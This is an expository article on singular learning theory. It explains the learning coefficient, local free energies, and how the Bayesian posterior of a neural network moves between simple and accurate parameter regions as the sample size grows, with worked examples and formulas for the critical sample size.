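# Internal model selection and Bayesian phase transitions in singular models

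## Singular models, the Bayesian posterior and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data when many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known models of this kind. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory in the late 1990s within Bayesian statistics, where learning means updating a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of picking the best one.

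A single network contains many candidate solutions, some simple but crude, others accurate but complex. Singular learning theory predicts that with little data, most of the posterior probability is on the simple ones, and that as data accumulates it moves to the accurate ones, often abruptly. This choice among solutions is called internal model selection, and an abrupt move from one to another is called a Bayesian phase transition. A separate conjecture holds that ordinary network training, which is not Bayesian, goes through stages that reflect the same tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy. Both the prediction and the conjecture depend on a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient, and defining it takes a few standard notions from statistics.

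### The ingredients of Bayesian learning

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w, a list of d numbers. In a neural network, w contains the weights. The data x_1, …, x_n are independent draws from an unknown true distribution q(x). If p(x|w) = q(x) for some w, then q is realisable. The prior φ(w) is a density that weights the parameters before any data are observed.

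The empirical loss of a parameter w is its average negative log-likelihood on the sample, L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w). The population loss L(w) is the expected value of L_n(w) under q. For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, L_n is the mean squared error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters after seeing the data. It is proportional to exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w). Because n multiplies the loss, small differences in loss matter more as n grows. If one parameter has a loss 0.01 higher than another, its relative density falls by a factor of e at n = 100 and e^100 at n = 10,000.

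To turn this product into a probability density one divides by its integral,

Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

which is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the dataset. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. The name comes from physics, and Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the full dictionary, with nL_n in the role of the energy. Z_n can be large for two reasons: some parameters fit very well, or a large volume of parameters fits fairly well. Statisticians have long used F_n to compare rival models, and the same integral over one region of a network's parameter space measures how much posterior weight that region receives.

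### A Gaussian that narrows, and a curve that does not

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. The entries of the Fisher information matrix are averaged products of the derivatives of log p with respect to the parameters, so the matrix measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the parameters change.

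In a regular model the population loss looks like a bowl near its unique minimum w_0: to good approximation it is a quadratic function with positive curvature in every direction. The exponential of −n times a quadratic is a Gaussian whose width shrinks like 1/√n. A hundred times more data makes it ten times narrower in every direction, and that is the whole story of regular Bayesian learning. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, trace the best-known shortcut for model comparison to this picture. The Gaussian integral contributes a factor n^(−d/2) to Z_n, and taking minus the logarithm yields the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

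F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter. The first term rewards fit and the second charges for each parameter.

Now take the smallest possible two-layer network, f(x) = abx, with two weights a and b. Suppose the truth is y = cx plus noise of variance one, and that x² averages to one. The excess of the population loss over its minimum is

K(a, b) = ½(ab − c)².

If c = 1, every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 is a perfect fit, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). Data can determine the product ab, but no amount of data can distinguish these points, because they make identical predictions. As the data grows, the posterior narrows across the curve but stays spread along it as far as the prior allows. The Fisher information matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is zero at every parameter.

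If c = 0, the perfect fits form a cross made up of the two axes a = 0 and b = 0. All the second derivatives of K vanish where the axes meet, so no Gaussian describes the posterior there.

Realistic networks have the same defect on a larger scale. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, note that in feedforward networks with ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weights. One reason is that doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Mixture models and hidden Markov models are singular too. A moderately large sample does not remove the problem. *Regular and Singular Models*, an online reproduction of one of Watanabe's simulations, shows the posterior of a singular mixture model for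 twelve samples of 1,000 points each. The posteriors are still not Gaussian, and their shape still varies from sample to sample.

### Complexity as the scaling of volume

Without a bowl there is no curvature to integrate, so the theory measures something cruder and more general: how much room there is near the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks to zero,

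V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, and it is always a rational number.

For a single parameter w with K(w) = w², the condition K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum, with more of the nearby parameters within the tolerance. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the good parameters when the tolerance halves.

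This differs from the more familiar idea of a flat minimum, which is about curvature. The loss 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w², but both have λ = 1/2 because curvature changes only the constant C.

With several parameters, independent contributions to λ add. The loss w_1² + w_2² has λ = 1, and a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. If K is quadratic in d′ directions and flat in the rest, then λ = d′/2, which Murfet and colleagues describe as half the number of directions that change the model. For f(x) = abx with c = 1, only movement across the hyperbola changes the model, so λ = 1/2, whereas a regular two-parameter model has λ = 1.

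For c = 0 counting directions fails. The matrix of second derivatives at the origin is zero, so a count based on its rank would give the model zero effective parameters there, as if nothing one did to a and b had any effect. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the theory, uses a degenerate minimum of this kind to argue for the volume definition. Measuring the area directly works fine. Inside the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the region a²b² < ε has area

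2√ε · (2 + log 1/ε).

So λ is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2. The extra area comes from the arms of the cross thickening towards the centre.

The general method reduces every case to products like this one. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees a change of variables after which K is locally a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element gains a factor of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of variables that attain it. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calculates λ = 3/4 for a small three-parameter network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, half of what its parameter count suggests.

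Finding the change of variables is hard, and exact values of the learning coefficient are known for only a few model families, including deep linear networks. For three-layer networks with general analytic activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound.

### The free energy of a singular model

Watanabe's central result puts λ and m into the free energy. As n grows,

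F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where w_0 is a parameter that minimises the population loss. The first term is the misfit of the best available parameter, and it grows in proportion to n. The second is the price of complexity, which grows far more slowly. The third is a small discount for multiplicity: at a million examples log n is about 13.8 and log log n about 2.6. O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

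A rough argument explains why a volume exponent appears here. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is much larger than 1/n. So, apart from the misfit term, Z_n is roughly the volume V(1/n), which scales like n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume gives the second and third terms. Most of the difficulty in the actual proof comes from handling the random difference between L_n and L.

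Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved the λ log n − (m−1) log log n form, and later work extended it to truths that the model cannot realise. The result requires a compact parameter space, a log-likelihood that is analytic in w, and relatively finite variance, which means that the log-likelihood's fluctuations are small where the excess loss is small. A realisable truth meets the last condition automatically, but Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that nobody knows how reasonable it is for real data.

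Setting λ = d/2 and m = 1, the values for a regular model, recovers the BIC. In a singular model with a smooth positive prior, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it. Murfet and colleagues point out that the BIC would almost always reject a large neural network because of its parameter count, but that the approximation behind the BIC does not hold for neural networks. When the truth is realisable, λ also controls the Bayesian generalisation error, which is about λ/n averaged over datasets.

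Drton and Plummer checked the prediction on a mixture of two Gaussians with three unknown parameters. They simulated 200 datasets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100, computed the marginal likelihood relative to the true distribution, and plotted twice its logarithm against log n. The slope should be −2λ. For data from a two-component mixture, the slope was −2.98, close to the BIC value of −3. For data from a single Gaussian, where the second component is redundant, it was −1.62, much closer to the value from singular theory, −1.5, than to the BIC value, which is still −3. The agreement with singular theory is good at surprisingly small n, but this model has three parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how much data a large network would need before the asymptotic formula becomes accurate.

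The experiment also shows that a singular model's complexity depends on the true distribution, unlike a regular model's. Drton and Plummer give the values for a regression with five outputs and three inputs, where the coefficient matrix is a product of two matrices, a larger version of ab. With inner dimension three, this model has 24 parameters, so its learning coefficient would be 12 if it were regular. The actual learning coefficient is 15/2 when the true coefficient matrix has full rank and 9/2 when it is zero.

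### Complexity near one parameter

The results so far describe the global minimum of the loss. Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient (LLC) by measuring the same volume inside a small ball around any local minimum. They estimate it by drawing samples with a noisy version of gradient descent. The samples come from a flattened posterior, which multiplies the log-likelihood by 1/log n and adds a quadratic penalty on distance to keep the samples near the chosen parameter. The estimate is n/log n times the average amount by which the samples' loss exceeds the loss at that parameter. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates match the known values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters.

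A high LLC means "complex" only in the sense of being hard for this parametrisation to specify. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model, w⁸f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f_2(x), in which f_1 is the identity function and f_2 a random lookup table. The lookup table has a learning coefficient of 1/16 and the identity 1/2, so the lookup table is the simpler solution by this measure. They suspect that the LLC matches intuitive complexity better in realistic networks, but they have not proved it.

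### Gradient training, saddles and plateaus

Almost nobody trains a network by computing a posterior. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps a single parameter w, estimates the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Progress slows near critical points, where the slope is zero. Some of these are minima, and others are saddles, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

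With c = 1, the network f(x) = abx has a saddle point at the origin, where the loss falls along the line a = b and rises along a = −b. If plain gradient descent on the population loss starts at a = b = 0.01 with a step size of 0.01, the excess loss drops by only 2 percent in the first 230 steps or so, but by almost three quarters by step 460. The loss curve therefore shows a plateau followed by a sudden fall, and a smaller starting point makes the plateau longer. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call a drop of this kind between plateaus a dynamical transition. Its resemblance to a jump of the posterior is suggestive, but the posterior jumps as the number of examples n grows, and training steps do not appear in the free energy.

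## How the posterior chooses between regions of one network

The free energy formula for a whole model depends only on its best parameters. We can find how much posterior mass a worse solution has, and whether it can ever have most of it, by applying the formula to one region of the parameter space at a time. The argument is adapted from how Bayesian statisticians choose between separate models.

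### From rival models to rival regions

Balasubramanian's *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (1997) gives a typical example of that problem, deciding whether a family of Gaussians or a family of fifty exponentials better describes some data. Bayes' rule gives each family a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. With equal prior probabilities, the family with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. The richer family may contain a better fit, but its marginal likelihood is an average over all its members, and most of them fit badly. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), a review of such methods, describes the resulting penalty as an Occam factor. In singular models, the learning coefficient determines the size of this penalty.

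One can treat a single network in the same way, with regions of its parameter space as the candidates. The weights in one region might ignore some feature of the input, while those in another use it. The posterior already has some of its mass in each region, so nobody has to list or score the candidates.

Balasubramanian gives the two families equal prior probabilities, for lack of a better choice. But a region's prior probability doesn't have to be chosen separately, since it is just the prior mass inside the region.

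### Splitting the marginal likelihood

Chen and colleagues derive the principle by covering the parameter space with finitely many regions W_α, which may overlap. Each region is a phase, and w_α is a parameter in that region with the lowest population loss. They choose a partition of unity, which is a set of smooth, nonnegative functions ρ_α(w), one per region, that vanish outside their own region and sum to 1 at every w. So ρ_α(w) is 1 if W_α is the only region containing w, and two overlapping regions might have values of 0.3 and 0.7 at a parameter they share.

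Because these functions add up to 1, inserting them leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged:

Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw = Σ_α ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) ρ_α(w) φ(w) dw.

Z_n(α) denotes the term for phase α. Its negative logarithm, F_n(α) = −log Z_n(α), is the local free energy of the phase. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, get the same sum more simply by dividing the parameter space into disjoint regions, so that no parameter has to be shared between regions.

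The posterior density is exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) divided by Z_n, so Z_n(α)/Z_n is the share of the posterior in phase α. The odds of two phases follow at once:

P(α)/P(β) = Z_n(α)/Z_n(β) = exp(F_n(β) − F_n(α)).

The relation between local free energy and posterior mass is exact so far. A phase whose local free energy is lower than another's by 1 has about 2.7 times the posterior mass, and a difference of 10 raises that ratio to about 22,000.

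Each Z_n(α) is also the marginal likelihood of a smaller learning problem, with the same model and data but with the parameters confined to W_α and ρ_αφ in place of the prior. (This new prior has total mass below 1, which only adds a constant to the free energy.) Watanabe's expansion therefore applies to each phase separately, provided that the region meets some conditions:

F_n(α) = nL_n(w_α) + λ_α log n − (m_α − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

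This is the local free energy formula. Here λ_α is the local learning coefficient at w_α, and m_α is its multiplicity.

The last step puts the phases back together. In the sum Z_n = Σ exp(−F_n(α)) the largest term usually dwarfs the others, so the free energy of the whole model is close to the smallest local one:

F_n ≈ min over α of [nL(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α].

The number c_α includes the log log n term, the random remainder and the prior mass of the region. The formula also uses the population loss L instead of the empirical loss L_n. Taking the minimum instead of the sum introduces only a small error, at most log k for k phases, or 0.69 for two. The error reaches this bound only when all the phases tie.

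Lee and colleagues write the comparison of two phases as log-odds. For a simple phase u and an accurate phase v, the log-odds in favour of u are

n(L_n(v) − L_n(u)) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n,

up to an error of order log log n. The first term is negative and grows in proportion to n. The second is positive and grows like log n. So u can have more of the posterior while n is small, but v must overtake it in the end.

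### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w, with a uniform prior between −2 and 2. Its excess loss is 0.001 + (w + 1)⁴ to the left of zero and (w − 1)² to the right. The left phase has a degenerate minimum with λ = 1/4 and an excess loss of 0.001, while the right phase has a regular minimum with λ = 1/2 and no excess loss. If we ignore sampling noise, the posterior weight of the left phase is proportional to about 1.81 · n^(−1/4) · exp(−0.001n), and that of the right phase to about 1.77 · n^(−1/2).

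At n = 100 the odds are 2.9 to 1 in favour of the wrong but degenerate phase. They peak at about 3.2 to 1 near n = 250 and are still 2.1 to 1 at n = 1,000, but by n = 10,000 they are about 2,150 to 1 against it. The odds never favour the wrong phase overwhelmingly, because a difference of 1/4 in λ multiplies them by only n^(1/4). In networks whose coefficients differ by several units, the odds can be much more lopsided on both sides of the switch.

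If the left phase had no excess loss, its odds would keep growing like n^(1/4), reaching about 10 to 1 at n = 10,000. The posterior therefore comes to favor the more degenerate of two equally accurate phases, but slowly. Lee and colleagues point out that such a pair could also show a transition to lower complexity, but only if the more complex phase has the better constant c, which can make it more probable at small n.

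### What a region needs to count as a phase

Chen and colleagues require each region to be compact and semi-analytic, to have a minimiser w_α in its interior, and to satisfy the relatively finite variance condition.

A semi-analytic set is defined by finitely many inequalities between analytic functions. This rules out boundaries that oscillate infinitely often near a minimiser, which the change of variables used to compute the learning coefficient could not straighten. Compactness ensures that finitely many coordinate patches are enough, which matters because λ is the smallest value over those patches, as Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. Neither requirement is very restrictive in practice, since closed and bounded sets defined by polynomial inequalities, including balls and boxes, satisfy both.

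A minimiser in the interior of a region matters more than one on its boundary. Suppose we cut a one-dimensional loss curve halfway down a slope. The lowest point of the upper piece is then at the cut, and the loss rises linearly from there. The length of the interval where the loss is within ε of this minimum is proportional to ε, so λ = 1, twice the regular value of 1/2. This value is a result of where we cut the curve and gives no information about a solution of the model. The coefficient is better behaved at interior points, where *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states that it does not change under analytic changes of coordinates.

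The requirement also excludes saddles, such as the origin in f(x) = abx with c = 1, even though gradient training can spend a long time near them. Every neighbourhood of a saddle contains points with lower loss, so a saddle never minimises the loss over a phase that surrounds it.

The prior must also be positive at w_α, a condition that Jeffreys' prior fails. Jeffreys' prior weights parameters by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and Balasubramanian argues for it because it gives equal weight to all distinguishable distributions. Watanabe notes that it vanishes at singularities and makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage of degenerate regions. Internal model selection in its usual form therefore relies on a prior spread over parameters rather than over the distributions they produce.

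### Why an inaccurate phase is the risky case

Relatively finite variance is the condition most likely to fail. Lau and colleagues split it into two requirements. First, all the best parameters in the region must give the same distribution. Second, for r(x, w) = log p(x|w_α) − log p(x|w), the mean of r must be at least some positive constant times the mean of r². The mean of r is the excess loss over w_α, and the mean of r² limits how far the sample average of r tends to stray from it.

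The first requirement fails, for example, if the true distribution is a standard Gaussian and a region's two best parameters give unit-variance Gaussians with means 1 and −1. Both are equally wrong, but any given sample fits one better than the other. The difference between their total log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of 2√n, which is 200 at n = 10,000, while log n is 9.2.

If the second requirement holds, the noise is about 1 wherever n times the excess loss is about 1, and it changes only the constant in the free energy. If the requirement fails, the noise can determine where in the region the posterior concentrates.

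A realisable truth satisfies both requirements, but this doesn't guarantee that they hold within each phase. A network may be able to represent the truth perfectly somewhere in its parameter space, but the best parameter in any other region is still wrong, so the truth is unrealisable for the learning problem confined to that region. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) shows that a closely related condition holds if the truth is realisable or the minimum is regular. This result doesn't cover minima that are both inaccurate and degenerate, such as those in the simple phases where the posterior is supposed to concentrate at small n.

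Watanabe constructs a one-parameter example in which the usual analysis fails. The data come from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian centred at the origin, and the model is a Gaussian of the same shape centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Near a = 0, the model's centre moves almost along a circle around the origin, so its distribution changes at first order in a while the excess loss is only a⁴/2. The volume definition gives λ = 1/4, but the noise term is √n · a · ξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable that depends on the sample.

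Balancing the noise against na⁴/2 lowers the free energy by roughly 0.6 · n^(1/3) when ξ = 1. This reduction is about 6 at n = 1,000, where the complexity term (1/4) log n is only 1.7. At n = 1,000,000, the reduction is about 60 and the complexity term is about 3.5. The local free energy formula is therefore false for such a region. The example is contrived, and it is hard to say how often neural networks have such minima. Chen and colleagues assume the condition for each phase, as Lau and colleagues do for each local minimum.

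### How much depends on the boundaries

The analyst chooses the regions, and Chen and colleagues admit to using the word "phases" rather loosely. Whether this choice matters depends on what lies on the boundaries between regions.

The exact position of a boundary between regions hardly matters if the loss there is high. In the one-weight example, moving the boundary from w = 0 to w = 0.2 reassigns only values of w where the excess loss is at least 0.64. At n = 100, the posterior density at those values is lower than at the right-hand minimum by a factor of at least e^64.

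A boundary that cuts through a connected set of equally good parameters changes the constants. For example, the model f(x) = abx fits perfectly on the hyperbola ab = 1, and one branch of it can be split at a = 1. Both halves have the same loss and λ = 1/2, so as n grows their posterior odds approach a fixed ratio that depends on the cut and the prior. No transition can occur between them, so there is little point in calling them two phases.

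Enlarging a region can also change its learning coefficient. For f(x) = ab²x and a true slope of zero, the excess loss is a²b⁴/2, which vanishes on both axes. A disc of radius 0.4 around the point (0, 0.5) includes part of only the axis a = 0, where λ = 1/2. A disc of radius 0.6 around the same point also includes part of the axis b = 0, where λ = 1/4, and these more degenerate points determine the free energy of the whole disc. Lau and colleagues therefore add a condition to their local formula that w_α must be at least as degenerate as any parameter in its neighbourhood with the same loss. If an enlarged region includes a parameter with lower loss, that parameter becomes the minimiser and the region represents a different solution.

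The theory takes a list of phases as input and ranks them. The ranking is robust when high loss separates the candidate solutions and each region contains one of them.

### Where the principle came from

Balasubramanian already had much of this idea. Most of that paper is about choosing between model families, but a discussion near the end covers different "saddlepoints" within one family. Physicists use this term for the points around which they expand an integral, which here are peaks of the likelihood, not saddles of the loss. Balasubramanian expected simpler, more robust peaks to dominate when data are scarce and more accurate ones to dominate when data are plentiful, and called this change a phase transition. Balasubramanian left examples to later work.

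In that account, two peaks of one family differ in simplicity only by a constant. The expansion assumes that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible, so every peak has the same complexity term, (d/2) log n, which cancels in the comparison. The remaining difference, in robustness, comes from determinants that do not grow with n. Balasubramanian discusses flat directions and proposes integrating over them separately. This works for a smooth curve of equally good parameters, such as ab = 1, but not where two such curves cross.

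Singular learning theory added a coefficient of log n that varies across parameter space. Chen and colleagues trace the principle to two books by Watanabe, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009, section 7.6) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018, section 9.4). In 2023, Chen and colleagues named it internal model selection, using the local learning coefficient that Lau and colleagues had just defined.

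### The Laplace approximation and its missing term

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why stochastic gradient descent finds solutions that generalise. In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, they argued that a wide minimum with a higher loss can outweigh a narrow one with a lower loss when there are few examples per parameter. They treated loss as energy and the width of a minimum as entropy. The tradeoff between the two is recognisably the same one that determines which region the posterior concentrates in.

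They derived it from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior near each minimum with a Gaussian. Each minimum then gets a weight proportional to exp(−nL_n)/√(det H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a degenerate minimum det H is zero, so this weight is infinite. In the one-weight example, the approximation would give the left phase infinite weight at every n, but its true weight is proportional to n^(−1/4) exp(−0.001n).

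The infinity arises because a term is missing. As in Balasubramanian's account, the power of n is the same at every minimum and cancels in any comparison, so only the determinants measure simplicity. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) presents Watanabe's formula as a generalisation of the Laplace approximation that holds for both regular and singular models. In that formula, the power of n depends on λ, and the balance between phases shifts with log n because λ differs between them.

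Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the eigenvalues of H are nonzero and that deep networks may violate this assumption. They trained a network with 1,320 parameters to tell aeroplanes from cars on 500 images, and about 10 percent of the eigenvalues were slightly negative. They discarded every eigenvalue smaller in magnitude than the most negative one and computed the entropy from the rest. Over 50 runs, solutions with higher entropy tended to have lower test error. This correlation may well be real, but the entropy depends on the cut-off. Lau and colleagues say that the Laplace formula is valid for a very benign kind of degeneracy, but not in general.

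### What the theorem covers

Watanabe's theorem describes a fixed region as n goes to infinity, whereas the exact formula for the odds holds at every n. Applied to every phase, the theorem implies that nearly all the posterior mass eventually lies in the phase with the lowest loss or, if several tie and give the same distribution, in the one with the lowest λ.

A switch from a simple phase to an accurate one, by contrast, happens at some finite n, long before the limit applies. Predicting it requires using the local free energy formula at a particular sample size, where the theorem gives no bound on the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tension and doubt that theory alone can resolve it. They treat it as an empirical question for each model and range of n.

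One difficulty is that the constants matter most when n is small, and there is no general method for calculating them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that the part from the remainder converges in distribution rather than to a fixed number, so it varies from one dataset to the next however large n is.

Replacing L_n with L adds a larger error. Suppose that phase β matches the true distribution, that phase α has an excess loss of 0.01, and that β's learning coefficient is higher by 1.5. At n = 1,000, α's misfit raises its expected free energy by 10 relative to β's, and its simplicity lowers it by 10.4, so the two are almost level. But for distributions this close, the log-likelihood ratio has a variance of about 0.02 per example, giving a standard deviation of about 4.5 over the whole sample. A deviation of that size multiplies or divides the odds by nearly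 90. In most datasets of this size, one phase therefore has the great majority of the posterior mass, but which one depends on the sample, so the posterior looks evenly split when averaged over many datasets.

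## The sample size at which the posterior switches

The local free energies also predict when an accurate phase overtakes a simple one. Let u be the simple phase and v the accurate one, and write ΔL = L(v) − L(u), Δλ = λ_v − λ_u and Δc = c_v − c_u. Chen and colleagues find the critical sample size n_cr by setting the two local free energies equal, which gives

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

The left-hand side is the free energy of v minus that of u, so it is also the log-odds in favour of u.

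### Solving the equation without the constant

With Δc = 0 the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL.

The right-hand side, which we call R, is the increase in learning coefficient per unit of loss removed. Lee and colleagues invert both sides of the condition, so v has more mass once log(n)/n falls below −ΔL/Δλ.

The left-hand side is positive for n above 1, so R must be positive too. Since the loss falls from u to v, ΔL is negative, and λ must therefore rise. If v had both the lower loss and the lower λ, both terms would favour v at every n and the posterior would not switch.

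For the posterior to switch, R must be greater than e, not just positive. As n increases from 1, n/log n falls from infinity to a minimum of e at n = e ≈ 2.7, then rises without limit. The equation n/log n = R therefore has two solutions when R is greater than e. The one below e is spurious. It appears because log n is zero at n = 1, which leaves only the loss term, and that term favors v. But the approximation is for large n and doesn't apply at one or two samples. The solution above e is n_cr.

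If R is less than e, the curves never cross and v leads at every n. The loss gap is then large enough relative to Δλ to outweigh the difference in complexity after only a few samples. Chen and colleagues restrict n to above 3 and say that a solution exists whenever the loss falls and λ rises. Strictly, R must also exceed about 2.7, but it is typically around 100 in the cases they study.

No elementary formula gives n_cr, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. For R = 1,000, starting at n = 1,000 and repeatedly replacing n with R log n gives 6,908, then 8,840, then 9,087, and the values converge to 9,118.

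### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How abrupt the switch is depends mostly on Δλ. Ignoring the constant term, the log-odds in favour of u are Δλ log n − n|ΔL|. They peak at n = R, where the odds are (R/e)^Δλ to 1.

For a loss gap of 0.01 and Δλ = 0.25, R = 25 and the critical sample size is about 120. The odds in favor of u peak at only 1.74 to 1, at n = 25, where u holds about 64 percent of the two phases' combined mass. That share then falls gradually, to 50 percent at n = 120 and 10 percent near n = 370.

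If the loss gap stays at 0.01 and Δλ rises to 10, then R = 1,000 and n_cr is about 9,100. At n = 1,000 the odds in favour of u exceed 10^25 to 1. v has almost no mass for thousands of samples, then its share rises from 10 percent to 90 percent over roughly 500 samples, between about n = 8,870 and n = 9,360.

The width of the changeover follows from the slope of the log-odds at n_cr. Their derivative is Δλ/n − |ΔL|, and at the crossing Δλ equals n_cr|ΔL|/log n_cr, so the log-odds fall by |ΔL|(1 − 1/log n_cr) per sample. Going from 90 percent u to 90 percent v means going from log 9 to −log 9, a total of 4.39. Therefore

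width ≈ 4.39 / (|ΔL|(1 − 1/log n_cr)).

For Δλ = 10 this gives 494 samples. The width in samples depends almost entirely on the loss gap, and a larger Δλ barely changes it. What a larger Δλ does is push the crossing to a larger n, so that the same width looks narrow by comparison. Dividing by n_cr makes this explicit:

width / n_cr ≈ 4.39 / (Δλ(log n_cr − 1)).

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write that the posterior can "jump" at critical sample sizes. This is a fair word if Δλ(log n_cr − 1) is much greater than 4.39. For the changeover to take less than a tenth of n_cr, Δλ must be at least 5.4 when n_cr is 10,000, or 3.4 when it is a million. When Δλ is a fraction of one, "drift" would be more accurate. (The width formula itself fails in the Δλ = 0.25 case, since u never reaches 90 percent there.)

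Lee and colleagues call these transitions first-order, by analogy with boiling water. In physics, the term means that the slope of the free energy changes abruptly, as the slope of the minimum of two curves does where they cross. But the actual free energy sums over both phases, which smooths out this kink, so with two fixed phases the posterior mass of each is always a smooth function of n.

### The accurate phase predicts better long before the switch

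The posterior moves to v at a larger sample size than the one at which v starts to give better predictions, because free energy penalises complexity more heavily than generalisation loss does. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) points out that complexity adds λ log n to the free energy but only λ to n times the generalisation loss, so optimising one is incompatible with optimising the other.

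A posterior confined to v predicts better on average than one confined to u once n|ΔL| exceeds Δλ, which happens at n = R. The full posterior switches to v only at n = R log n. With Δλ = 10, v would predict better from about 1,000 samples on, but u keeps most of the mass until 9,100. The odds in favour of u peak at n = R, where v becomes the better predictor. The simple phase can therefore dominate the posterior at sample sizes where the other phase generalises better.

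### Local and global transitions

Chen and colleagues rank a network's phases by posterior mass at each sample size n. They call a swap between two phases in this ranking a local transition. If the swap is for first place, so that one phase dominates the posterior before it and the other after, the transition is also global. A network usually has more than two phases, so two phases can swap places while both have little of the mass. Most of their statements about transitions concern local ones.

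In this example, three phases have equal constants. Phase A has λ = 2 and an excess loss of 0.10, and phase C has λ = 6 and an excess loss of 0.02. Phase B is in between, with λ = 4. The table gives the critical sample sizes for two possible values of B's excess loss.

| Crossing | B's excess loss is 0.07 | B's excess loss is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| B overtakes A | 399 | 215 |
| C overtakes A | 282 | 282 |
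| C overtakes B | 215 | 399 |

All three pairs of phases cross in both columns. If B's excess loss is 0.07, the only global transition is from A to C at n = 282, where B has about 3 percent of the mass. If it is 0.05, B dominates from n = 215 to n = 399, and A and C still cross at n = 282, where B has 89 percent of the mass. So pairwise critical sample sizes alone are not enough to determine which phases will ever dominate.

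### The convex-hull rule

If the constants are negligible, a plot of the phases shows which one dominates at a given n. Dividing nL + λ log n by n gives L + tλ, where t = log n/n, and the dominant phase is the one with the smallest sum. Plot each phase as a point with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. The sum is constant along any line of slope −t. If we slide such a line up from below, the first point it touches is the dominant phase.

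If a line touches only one point, that point is a corner of the lower convex hull, which is shaped like a string stretched tight underneath all the points. As n grows beyond e, t falls from 1/e towards zero, so the line becomes flatter and its point of contact moves from corner to corner, towards higher λ and lower loss. A phase above the hull never dominates, even if its loss is lower than that of every simpler phase. In the example, the line from A to C has a loss of 0.06 at λ = 4, so B is above the line if its loss is 0.07 and below it if its loss is 0.05.

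The same geometry restricts the order of transitions. Suppose that a phase gives way to a second at n_1, and that the second gives way to a third at a larger n_2. Since n/log n increases with n beyond e, the ratio −Δλ/ΔL must be larger for the later transition. Taking reciprocals and reversing the sign gives

ΔL_2/Δλ_2 > ΔL_1/Δλ_1.

Both slopes are negative, so the later one is shallower, and each further unit of λ reduces the loss by less than the previous one. Chen and colleagues derive this condition for any such sequence of transitions, whether local or global. They also find a phase above the hull in a small autoencoder that has a lower loss than a simpler neighbour but never dominates, either in the formula or in samples from the posterior.

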